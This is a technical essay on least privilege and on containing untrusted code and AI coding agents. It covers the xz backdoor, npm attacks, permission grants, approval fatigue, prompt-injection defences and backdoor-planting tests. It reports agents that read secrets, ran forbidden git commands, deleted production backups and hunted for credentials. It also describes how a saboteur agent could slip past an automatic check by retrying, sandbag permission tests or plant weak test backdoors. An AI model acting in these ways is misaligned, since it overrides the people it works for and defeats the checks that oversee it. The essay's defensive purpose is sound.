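Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this among its design principles.

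Most programs don't apply the principle to their own components. The operating system gives permissions to a process (a running program), and an imported library becomes part of the process that loads it. If the library opens a file, the kernel receives a request from the process, with nothing to show which component made it. The library can usually read and change the rest of the program's memory too. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites an estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 others from 40 maintainers. An application that loads such a package normally gives its own permissions to the package and all its dependencies.

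### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to some of his Linux machines were using a lot of processor time. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma, a compression library from the xz project (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

The login server, OpenSSH, doesn't itself use the compression library liblzma. Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, which manages a machine's services. The systemd library that sends this report depends on liblzma for other features, so liblzma was running inside the program that decides who may log in.

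Freund thought one of xz's own developers was probably directly involved. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was in the released archives but not in the public source repository. The code checked that it was running inside the login server, then changed the server's table of function addresses so that a step in checking a user's key ran the attacker's code. Freund hadn't worked out exactly what input that code accepted, but he expected it to give an attacker access or let them run commands. Few distributions had adopted the affected versions outside pre-releases.

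The backdoor would have failed if the login server had run liblzma in separate memory and allowed it only to receive and return bytes, because the backdoor had to change the server's memory. A rule against opening files and network connections might not have stopped it, since a program can change its own memory without asking the operating system. The login server didn't need compression to send its status report, so the strictest form of least privilege would have been to leave liblzma out. OpenSSH's developers later added a way to send the report without the systemd library.

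A confined liblzma could still return altered data. Some Linux distributions use it to unpack software, so it could add a backdoor to a program during unpacking. To catch this, the publisher can hash the files before compressing them, and the installer can check the unpacked files against the hash. The hash has to reach the installer without passing through liblzma. The library could also return malformed data that exploits a bug in the program receiving it, so that program has to check the data.

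### What enforces the limits

| Mechanism | What it limits | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission flags in Deno and Node.js | The whole program | The JavaScript runtime |
| Per-dependency permissions | Each package's access to files, the network and other resources | The language runtime, added checks or a monitor in the kernel |
| Object capabilities | Each component, to the objects it has received | The programming language |
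| WebAssembly and RLBox | A library's access to memory and outside functions | Checks that the compiler adds, or the WebAssembly runtime |
| CHERI | The memory each compartment can reach | The processor |

Deno and Node.js both run JavaScript outside a browser. Deno gives a program no access to files or the network unless the user grants it with a flag, which can name a particular folder or server. Node.js has a similar mode that the user can switch on. These flags apply to every package in the program, so flatmap-stream would have the same permissions as the rest of the wallet.

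Giving each dependency its own permissions makes that separation. Cornelissen and Balliu's NodeShield gives each npm package a list of up to seven permissions. It runs the package's code in a separate namespace that lacks the functions the package isn't allowed to use, and it checks every import. *ZTDJAVA* (Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) adds checks to the core Java classes that open files, connect to servers and start other programs. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) monitors a Go program's system calls from inside the kernel and uses the chain of function calls to work out which package made each system call.

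With object capabilities, a component can use only the objects that other code has given it. Holding an object gives the component permission to use it, so no central list is needed. To let a component write to one log file, the program passes it an object that can write to that file and do nothing else. The component has no general function for opening files by name. The tool LavaMoat builds on a restricted form of JavaScript that works this way, but Cornelissen and Balliu note that some existing code has to change to run in it.

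None of these language-level mechanisms would have contained liblzma, which is written in C and can access memory directly. Cornelissen and Balliu acknowledge that compiled code can bypass NodeShield, so a package with permission to load such code effectively has every permission.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that confines a library to its own block of memory and the functions it is given. RLBox, a toolkit that Firefox uses to isolate some of its libraries, also treats every value that comes back from a library as untrusted. The program won't compile until its developers have dealt with each of those values, normally by writing a check. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces memory addresses with ones that carry limits on where and how a component may use them. The processor enforces these limits and prevents software from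 forging an address. CHERI requires new hardware, and developers have to recompile their programs for it.

All these boundaries depend on how the team divides up its code. If an untrusted model writes functions throughout an application, a per-package list can't separate them from the rest. The team first has to put the model's code in separate packages.

### Results on real attacks and vulnerabilities

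*Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with only four permissions and replays three real attacks against it, including event-stream. *Mir* (2020) sets finer limits, such as whether a library may read, change or run a particular part of another component.

| Study | Language | Result | Added running time |
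|---|---|---|---|
| *Mir* | JavaScript | Stopped 16 real attacks, one after a manual change to the permissions | About 1.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | JavaScript | Stopped 3 of 3 malicious updates | 0.2% on average |
| Amusuo and colleagues | Java | Blocked exploits of 15 of 15 accidental vulnerabilities | Median of about zero |
| Cornelissen and Balliu | JavaScript | Stopped 66 of 67 malicious samples | 0.3% to 2% per server request |
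| Cesarano and colleagues | Go | Identified malicious packages in 98% of cases | 1.3% to 5.1% |

In the Go study, monitoring the program as a whole identified the malicious packages in only 32% of cases. If any benign package in a program uses the network, a whole-program monitor can't treat a network connection as suspicious.

NodeShield's result of 66 out of 67 needs some qualification because only four of the packages were established ones that turned malicious in an update and attacked when the program ran. NodeShield stopped three of those but missed node-ipc, whose earlier, harmless version already had the file and network permissions that the attack used. Many of the other samples were malicious from the start. To stop some of those, a developer would have to review the permissions the package requests and refuse some.

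Most malicious npm packages attack before run time, through scripts that run during installation. After exclusions, Cornelissen and Balliu had 1,594 such packages and 41 that attacked at run time. They tested only five of the installation attacks and recommend other tools for them. A sandbox around the installation step would cover these attacks better.

In tests, two of 29 known techniques for breaking out of JavaScript sandboxes worked against NodeShield, compared with eleven against an earlier tool. The two that worked only let the attacker tamper with objects that all packages share.

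#### How many packages need permissions

Ferreira and colleagues estimated which permissions 604,159 npm packages need. About 32% needed none, and 59% needed "all", which switches the protection off. Most of the 59% didn't need "all" for their own code but inherited it, because the system requires a package to have every permission its dependencies have. The 59% estimate was also somewhat too high, since a manual check of 30 packages found 7 that had received "all" unnecessarily.

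Amusuo and colleagues ran nine Java applications with 103 dependencies in total and found that the dependencies used very few permissions. Forty-six of them contained code that could access files, but only four read a file and one wrote to one. None connected to the network or ran a command. A strict list of allowed permissions would therefore be empty for most of these dependencies, at least for the work the applications did in the test.

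#### What breaks and what slows down

NodeShield was incompatible with three of the 86 packages and applications that Cornelissen and Balliu tried. In a separate test of 24 harmless applications, it raised 18 false alarms and correctly allowed 387 actions. That test exercised only about 15% of the applications' code on average, so daily use could trigger more false alarms.

The servers also used 43% to 251% more memory. Short command-line programs took 32% to 434% longer to run because NodeShield does most of its work at start-up. The start-up delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but it could annoy a developer who runs a tool hundreds of times a day.

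In the Java study, the researchers generated the permissions by running each application's test cases and recording what every dependency did. The applications then ran without trouble, but this was on the same test cases. A function that the tests never used could fail in production, just as debloating tools have trouble with error handling.

### A permission list for Case A

Flatmap-stream only had to transform data, so a team working from that description would give it no permissions. NodeShield can also infer a list of permissions by scanning a package's code. For the malicious version of flatmap-stream, it inferred one permission, access to system information, because the obfuscation hid the rest.

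| What the malicious code did | Permission needed | Empty list | Inferred list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's description to use as a key | System information | Blocked | Allowed |
| Decrypted the hidden code | Cryptography | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copied itself into another library's file | Files | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sent private keys from users' wallets | Network | Not covered | Not covered |

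The empty list stops the attack at the first step, and the inferred list stops it at the second. The attacker could have avoided the second block by including a decryption routine in the package, since decryption is only arithmetic. The line denying file access is the important one, because the malicious code had to change a file to get into the released wallet.

Denying flatmap-stream network access wouldn't have stopped the theft. By the time the malicious code sent the keys, it was running as part of another library on users' phones and computers, with that library's permissions.

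Event-stream had reached Copay through npm-run-all, a tool the developers used during builds. Cornelissen and Balliu ran this tool under NodeShield with both versions of event-stream. The harmless version worked normally, and NodeShield stopped the attack in the malicious one, even with the inferred list. Copay's developers would have needed this protection on the machine that built the release.

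Setting permissions by scanning a package's code gives a malicious package whatever permissions its code openly uses, so a team shouldn't rely on scanning for code from an untrusted model. It's safer to list the permissions the task requires before the model writes the code, and to look closely at any request for more.

### Why Case B passes

The login check in Case B needs no permission to use files, the network or anything else outside itself, and neither does the backdoor's comparison with the secret value. Even if the saboteur hides that value behind a hash, it can write the hash function as ordinary arithmetic, so the honest and backdoored versions both pass with an empty list of permissions.

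Cesarano and colleagues say their system doesn't cover weakened input checks or logic errors that use no new system resources. Amusuo and colleagues examined 118 serious vulnerabilities in Java libraries and found that 18% were access-control flaws, which their system also excludes. These flaws could let someone into an application without using any operating system resource.

The xz backdoor also attacked a login, but isolation could have stopped it because liblzma had no part in the login decision and had to interfere with another component's memory. In Case B, the malicious code is inside the component that makes the decision, so that component needs another defence, such as a proof. Isolating the other components makes a proof more worthwhile, because a verified login check is little use if any library in the program can overwrite it.

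### The confused deputy

A component without permission to do something may be able to get another component to do it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder contained the system's billing records. A user without permission to change those records could ask the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler would overwrite them. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

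The same thing can happen between packages. Suppose flatmap-stream can't write files but can call a logging package that can. If the logging package accepts any file name, flatmap-stream can use it to change another library.

Ferreira and colleagues prevent this by letting a package import another only if it has all of that package's permissions. To import the logging package, flatmap-stream would itself need permission to write files, which the developer would have to approve. But this rule is also why so many npm packages in their study ended up with every permission.

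Amusuo and colleagues check the whole chain of calls. When the logging package tries to write a file, every dependency in the chain must have permission for that file, either directly or through another component. Flatmap-stream has no such permission, so the write fails. The check can miss part of the chain if one component leaves a task for an independent thread or process to run later.

NodeShield enforces a narrow list of permissions for each package but shows developers a combined list that adds the permissions of everything the package depends on. A developer might then notice that a text-formatting package can indirectly write files. If the developer approves it anyway, NodeShield doesn't stop the package from misusing its dependency. Enforcing the combined list would be worse, because each package would inherit its dependencies' permissions. In one test, an attacker exploited a flaw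 in an image-resizing package to try to reach files, and NodeShield blocked the attempt only because the package hadn't inherited file access.

Object capabilities would have solved Hardy's original problem, because the user would have had to give the compiler an object that could write to the billing file, and the user didn't have one. This works only if programs pass the objects themselves. If the logging package holds an object for a whole folder and accepts file names as text, a caller can still use it to write to files in that folder that the caller has no permission to change.

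### Limits on agents' tools

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that the model asks to run. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude 4.5 Haiku leaked a secret key by combining two permitted actions, each harmless on its own. It used one tool to copy a settings file containing the key into a project, and another to publish the project on GitHub.

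Their system, from Brown University, lets the permissions change with each use of a tool:

1. An analysis program reads the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting a server.
2. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that has such an effect.
3. The analysis program checks that no operation lacks a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the sandbox's settings.
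4. Each time the agent uses the tool, software on the user's side decides what to allow, for example writing only inside the current project.

In the GitHub example, if the settings file contains a secret, the system can hide that file from the publishing tool and publish the rest of the project.

Adam and colleagues tested this in three scenarios, each with one version that did what the user intended and one that went wrong. Their system made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone got five right, and one fixed sandbox around all the tools got three, the same number as allowing everything would. The fixed sandbox blocked one harmful action, but it also blocked a legitimate change to a settings file.

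The researchers call these results preliminary. They designed the scenarios themselves, replayed recorded sessions, and didn't measure the overhead. They also assumed that something else supplies a correct policy for each action, which may be the hardest part. The analysis worked on tools written in Rust and would probably reject more legitimate tools in Python or JavaScript, whose behaviour is harder to predict from the code. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. Even then, a tool that writes the wrong contents to a permitted file would pass.

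### Why permission lists widen over time

Missing permissions cause errors, so somebody soon adds them, but nobody has an immediate reason to remove unnecessary permissions, which cause no errors. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable blanket restrictions that interfere with their work.

Updates to any one package rarely need more permissions. Ferreira and colleagues followed a year of updates to 100 widely used npm packages and all their dependencies, and only 27 of 5,042 updates needed more permissions than the previous version. But applications have many dependencies. The average permission list in the NodeShield study covered 78 packages. If each had ten updates a year and asked for more permissions at the same rate, the team would get about four requests a year. If it approved them all, it would add permissions to the list on about 20 occasions over five years.

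New dependencies add much more to review. Cornelissen and Balliu examined the history of six server projects and found that when a change affected the dependencies, developers would have had 0.7 to 12.8 permissions to review on average, depending on the project. Someone who has to check a dozen permissions before finishing another task may well approve them all.

The team can record which permissions each component uses and remove those that have gone unused for several months. Like removing unused code, this can break something that is rarely needed, such as a backup component that uses a permission only when a disk fails. Amusuo and colleagues offer a mode that reports violations without blocking them, so the team can test a shorter list of permissions before enforcing it. The team shouldn't use that mode for code from an untrusted model, because the code could steal something through a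 single unblocked violation.

A patient saboteur can also get a permission approved by adding a useful feature that needs it, such as one that uses the network, and then put the payload in a later update. That update would need no new permissions, so it would pass in the same way as the attack in node-ipc. When a new feature needs another permission, the team can put the feature in a separate component and leave the original component's permissions unchanged.

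## Setting permissions and approvals for a coding agent

A coding agent needs its own permissions, set before any of its code runs, because the agent itself reads files, runs commands, installs packages and sometimes releases the result. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents normally inherit the file access, credentials and network connections of whoever starts them, although under the principle of least privilege they would start with none. An agent attempting sabotage with that much access can copy secrets or change the running system directly, so it doesn't need to hide a backdoor in its code.

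### Six grants to decide on

For each kind of access, the team chooses what the agent gets by default and when it needs approval. Approval can come from a person, a trusted model or a fixed rule, but not from another copy of the untrusted model.

| Grant | Default for an untrusted agent | When a second party must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Readable files | The project, without its secrets | For anything outside the project |
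| Writable files | A separate working copy of the code | For tests, settings and release scripts |
| Network destinations | None, or a read-only package server | For every new address |
| Credentials | Temporary ones for a single task | For every new or wider credential |
| Merging into the main code | No right to merge | Always |
| Deploying to users | No right to deploy | Always |

Letting an agent read a secret is risky because the secret can turn up later in its code or network requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a user report that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, opened a project's file of secrets without permission while trying to fix a test. Such a file is safest outside every folder the agent can read. The permission check also has to follow any links in a path before approving it, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere.

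Another user had given Codex written instructions not to use git, the tool that tracks versions of code. Codex ran a git command anyway and discarded six hours of unsaved work. A working copy limits this kind of damage, especially if a separate program saves it often. Anthropic's Cowork also lets the user share a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletions.

Credentials can do more damage than file access because they often work on other machines. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report of an agent that destroyed a production volume and all its backups in nine seconds. Deleting the backups should have required a credential that the agent didn't have. Agents also look for more access than they were given. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent that failed to log in to a service began searching the computer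 for other credentials.

Merging adds the agent's change to the main code that everybody builds on, and deploying puts it into use. By default, Claude Code's automatic check lets the agent upload changes to its own working branch but blocks it from uploading directly to the main code or deploying to production. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, suggests a similar division for an accounting agent, which could propose corrections to invoices but would need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment.

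*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether an agent needs a permission by running a task with every requested permission, then removing individual permissions and checking whether the agent can still finish. A malicious agent could fail on purpose whenever it lacks a permission it wants, so a team should run this test with a trusted model if one can do the task.

### Why approving every command fails

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change, command and network connection. According to Anthropic's account of May 2026, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which most commands run without a prompt, and prompts fell by 84%.

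A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and also gives more direct evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results when it made the automatic check the default.

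People are more willing to reject a whole plan than a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about design rather than safety. Still, a team will probably make better use of a reviewer's attention by asking them to make a few large decisions, such as whether to merge a finished change.

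The automatic check is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for something dangerous. Anthropic reported in May that the check caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. That figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

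Anthropic tuned Claude Code's automatic check to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, but a saboteur would try to evade it. After improvements, the check still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research had written to test it. Claude Code switches to asking a person for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 77% of the time. A team with an untrusted agent should therefore stop it the first time the check blocks something serious, such as an attempt to send out a secret.

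Sometimes neither the user nor the model notices a harmful request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included one, and the agent carried it out in 24 of 25 tries. Because the request came from the user, a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack. Those limits apply no matter who intends the harm, including the agent itself.

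### An allowed address grants everything behind it

The Cowork data leak, mentioned in the section on sandboxes, shows that allowing an agent to reach an address lets it use every function available there. The network filter checked only where a request was going, and it allowed requests to Anthropic's service, which also stores files for other customers. Files from the user's folder could therefore end up in an outsider's account.

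The remedy is to give the virtual machine a temporary token and have the filter reject any request to Anthropic's service that doesn't carry it, so an outsider's key no longer works. The token has fewer rights than the user's own credentials, which stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. It works for one session and can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Anthropic put the filter inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' programs. With an untrusted agent, the team also has to make sure the agent can't change the filter.

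A session token limits whose account the agent can use, but not what the agent sends there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can therefore leak sensitive data in a plausible message. An agent with access to a code-hosting site could leak data there in the same way. If the agent only needs to download one project, the team can have another program download it and leave the site off the agent's list of allowed sites.

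### What a strict policy costs

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how well coding agents work under an enforced security policy. They gave 12 agents the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work at the command line. Each agent was a model together with its control software, such as Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. It tried every task three times at each of three levels:

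- At the open level, the agent had administrator rights and could use the whole network and change any file.
- At the second level, it lost its administrator rights.
- At the strict level, it could also contact only a fixed list of about 205 domains and write only to a few folders. The policy removed the remaining ways to gain extra privileges, but the agent could still read every file.

The operating system enforced the limits. The researchers didn't tell the agents about them, so an agent learned of a limit only when an action failed.

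All 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict policy. The table shows the three most extreme results.

| Model | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the policy prohibited. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strict policy. Removing administrator rights caused about three quarters of the loss on these tasks, and the remaining restrictions together lowered the success rate by less than two points.

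The agents rarely gave up. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times at both the open and strict levels on each of two tasks. On one task, it succeeded in 84% of runs at both levels, but the typical cost nearly tripled. On the other, its success rate fell from 90% to 29%. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source code or using substitute data.

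This persistence makes sabotage harder to recognise. About a third of the strict runs with complete records included at least one blocked action, and runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals. The agents were presumably trying to finish their tasks, so a blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent. A workaround can also bring in unplanned software, which the team has to check like any other new dependency.

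A team can estimate how much a policy will hinder its agents before adopting it. The benchmark includes a working solution for each task, and 50 of these still worked under the strict policy. On those tasks, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could similarly rerun its past jobs under a proposed policy to see which ones break.

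Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They used one benchmark to measure the downsides of the restrictions, and did not test how well the restrictions protect against an attack.

### Policies enforced outside the model

A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't distinguish a useful email from a harmful one. Several systems therefore check each tool call against a more detailed policy. Their designers mainly wanted to stop prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page, email or file makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

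CaMeL, published in 2025, separates the model that plans from the text that might mislead it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model reads untrusted text, such as an email, but can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
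4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

Text in an email can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists when the second model reads the email. The text might still change a value that the plan uses, such as a recipient's address, so CaMeL also checks the labels.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission policy that changes as the agent works. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A rule might let the agent upload code only to a branch called login-fix. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody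 has to approve it. In the researchers' test, 6% of changes needed approval.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted hostile text, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. These results assume a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

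CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. However, in a later test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its policy checks switched on completed only 18 of 48 tasks. In a test on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. Progent let through 676 but completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, compared with about 29% for CaMeL.

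Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is too easy a test for these systems, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan mid-task. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and used them to test the defences with four models.

| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% to 60% | 12% to 38% |
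| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 3% to 25% | 0% to 1.7% |

CaMeL failed because it fixes the plan in advance. Progent did poorly at choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools and blocked ones that the agent needed. Most programming resembles these tasks more than AgentDojo's, since an agent fixing a bug has to read an error message before it can choose its next step. CaMeL may still suit routine jobs with the same steps each time, such as updating a package and running the tests.

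### When the agent itself is the saboteur

Progent assumes an honest user and an unmodified agent, and CaMeL trusts the model that writes the plan. If that model is malicious, it can write a harmful plan without any hostile email, so keeping untrusted text away from it gives no protection. CaMeL's check before each tool call can still work, because the interpreter runs it outside the model. If a policy lets only the team read a file, the interpreter can refuse to send its contents to anyone else, even if a malicious model wrote the plan.

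This requires someone other than the saboteur to write the policy, so with Progent, a trusted model or a person should write the rules and decide on requests for more access. The untrusted agent will often have a plausible reason for such a request, so a careless approver like the one in the AgentDojo test would be much more dangerous here. The low attack rates in those tests also don't carry over, because they measure how often hostile text changed an agent's behaviour, whereas a saboteur already intends harm.

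*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports a test closer to this situation. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, Muruaga inserted a harmful call directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. Muruaga's system records what the agent has done in a session and prohibits certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. It also compares each action with the declared task.

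| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the remaining successes used the same kind of action as the legitimate task. The list of prohibited combinations also has to be complete. In another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. In ordinary use, the agent's task completion rate was 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points lower. This is a single-author preprint. The inserted calls came from a benchmark, so the test doesn't measure what a saboteur would do if it could study the rules before choosing its actions.

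*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) also assumes that the agent's software may be entirely hostile. The system keeps protected data outside the agent and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. When the agent tries to send something, a policy program must approve the exact request, including the recipient. A separate program fills in the protected data and carries out the request only if it still matches the approval.

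A software team can use the same idea for merging. The second party approves a hash of the finished change, and if the agent then edits even one character, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses. Keeping data away from the agent is harder in programming, because an agent can't repair code it isn't allowed to read, but the team can still keep passwords and customer records out of its reach.

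### Limiting Case B after the agent has written it

None of these policies stops the agent from writing the backdoor in Case B, because writing the login check is its job. The team can still limit what happens to the code afterwards.

#### Separate rights to write and to ship

The agent writes the login check in its working copy and submits it. A program that the agent can't change then runs the independent tests and checks any required proof, or a trusted model rewrites the function. The second party can merge only the exact version that passed these checks or that the trusted model wrote. A machine that the agent can't write to builds the release from the merged code, which keeps the agent from adding anything after the review. Another person can hold the right to deploy, so one careless approval isn't enough to release the code.

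In Case B, the secret value then reaches users only if the backdoor gets through every check before the merge. If the team skips the checks and the second party approves changes as readily as users approve prompts, separating the rights hardly helps. The agent also mustn't be able to lower the standard for merging, for example by editing the tests or the list of required approvals.

#### Staged release

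In a staged release, the team gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands it gradually. Suppose there are a million accounts and the new login check handles 1% of them. If the check has a backdoor that accepts any user name with a secret value, an attacker who knows that value can get into only those 10,000 accounts. The team can choose accounts with little access for this first stage.

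The choice of login check has to depend on the account. If the system instead sends a random 1% of login attempts to the new check, an attacker can keep trying the same account. After 300 attempts, there is about a 95% chance that at least one has reached the new check, where the backdoor lets the attacker in.

Waiting longer at 1% probably won't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary users won't enter the secret value and a patient attacker can wait for the full release. The team learns more if it also runs the old, trusted check on every login during the staged release, as in voting at run time. The first use of the secret value then makes the two checks disagree, so the system can refuse the login and alert the team. This works as long as the login rules are the same in both versions.

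#### Reversible changes

The team should be able to return to the old login check within minutes. For this, it needs a copy of the old version that the agent can't delete, and the new version must store access codes in a format the old one can read. If the format has to change, the team can change it separately, after the new check has been in use for a while.

Rolling back the new login check stops new logins through the backdoor, but an attacker who is already logged in may stay logged in. The team also has to end every session opened through the new check and replace any credentials those sessions could reach. To find out which accounts the attacker used, the team needs login records that the agent can't alter. It can't recover data the attacker has already copied.

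## Measuring the protection and adding up the risk

A team can test its defences by planting its own backdoors in a copy of the code, running the copy through the defences, and counting how many of the planted backdoors still work. It can't count the real backdoors that get through, because nobody knows they are there.

### Planting known flaws

This idea comes from error seeding, a method that the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed in the early 1970s for estimating how many errors a program contains. Somebody adds n known errors at random places, and testers search the program without knowing which errors are planted. Suppose they find k of the planted errors and m original ones. If both are equally easy to find, the testers have found about the same share of each, so the original number N is roughly

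N ≈ n × m ÷ k

If the testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 12 original ones, the estimate is 50 × 12 ÷ 40 = 15 original errors, of which 3 are still in the program. The uncertainty is large with counts this small. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits.

The weak point is the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* states as a condition of the formula. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommends models that allow some defects to be harder to detect than others. Even when the real errors are accidental, it's hard to plant enough that are as obscure as those left late in testing. A saboteur widens this gap in difficulty because it chooses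 where to hide its backdoors with the defences in mind.

Mills's estimate also breaks down if the testers find no original backdoors, since it then comes to zero however many they missed. For defences that work without detection, the more useful number is the share of planted backdoors that survive. A team can measure it in five steps:

1. Copy some finished tasks that resemble the real work, and keep the copies away from anything that could be released.
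2. Describe every defence to the people and models who will write the backdoors, and let them practise against it. Ask for both side-effect and in-function payloads, with harmless stand-ins for the damage.
3. Enter each trigger and confirm that the payload works, so that backdoors that never worked don't count as successes for the defence.
4. Mix the backdoored copies with clean ones and send them all through the defences in the usual way, without telling the trusted model or the reviewers which are which.
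5. Enter each trigger again and count the payloads that still work. Check the clean copies too, to see how much legitimate behaviour the defences broke.

The untrusted model is a good choice to write the test backdoors because it's the strongest programmer available. But if it is a saboteur, it could submit weak ones to make the defences look better than they are, so people and models from other developers should write some too. If the team improves a defence after a backdoor gets past it, the team needs new backdoors for the next test, because the improved defence may stop only the ones it was built to stop.

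### The rule of three

If none of n planted backdoors survives and the trials are independent, the team can be 95% confident that the survival rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. With no survivors, the bound is about 5% after 60 trials and 1% after 300.

If one backdoor survives, the team needs 93 trials to support the 5% bound that 60 trials with no survivors would have supported. The trials must also differ from each other, because testing 60 backdoors built from one template provides little more evidence than testing one.

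The calculation gives much weaker guarantees for the tests in earlier sections than their headline results suggest. The bounds below are exact, because the rule of three is only approximate for small numbers.

| Test | Attacks tried | Attacks that got through | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueChip, malicious circuits | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Lexo, malicious components | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Per-dependency permissions in Java, exploits of accidental flaws | 15 | 0 | 18% |
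| NodeShield, all malicious samples | 67 | 1 | 7% |
| NodeShield, established packages that turned malicious in an update | 4 | 1 | 75% |

Event-stream was an established package that became malicious in an update, so for attacks like Case A the relevant bound is 75%, even though NodeShield stopped nearly everything in the full set. These bounds hold only for attacks like the ones tried. None of the tests used a random sample of the attacks a capable saboteur would write, and no statistical formula can correct for that.

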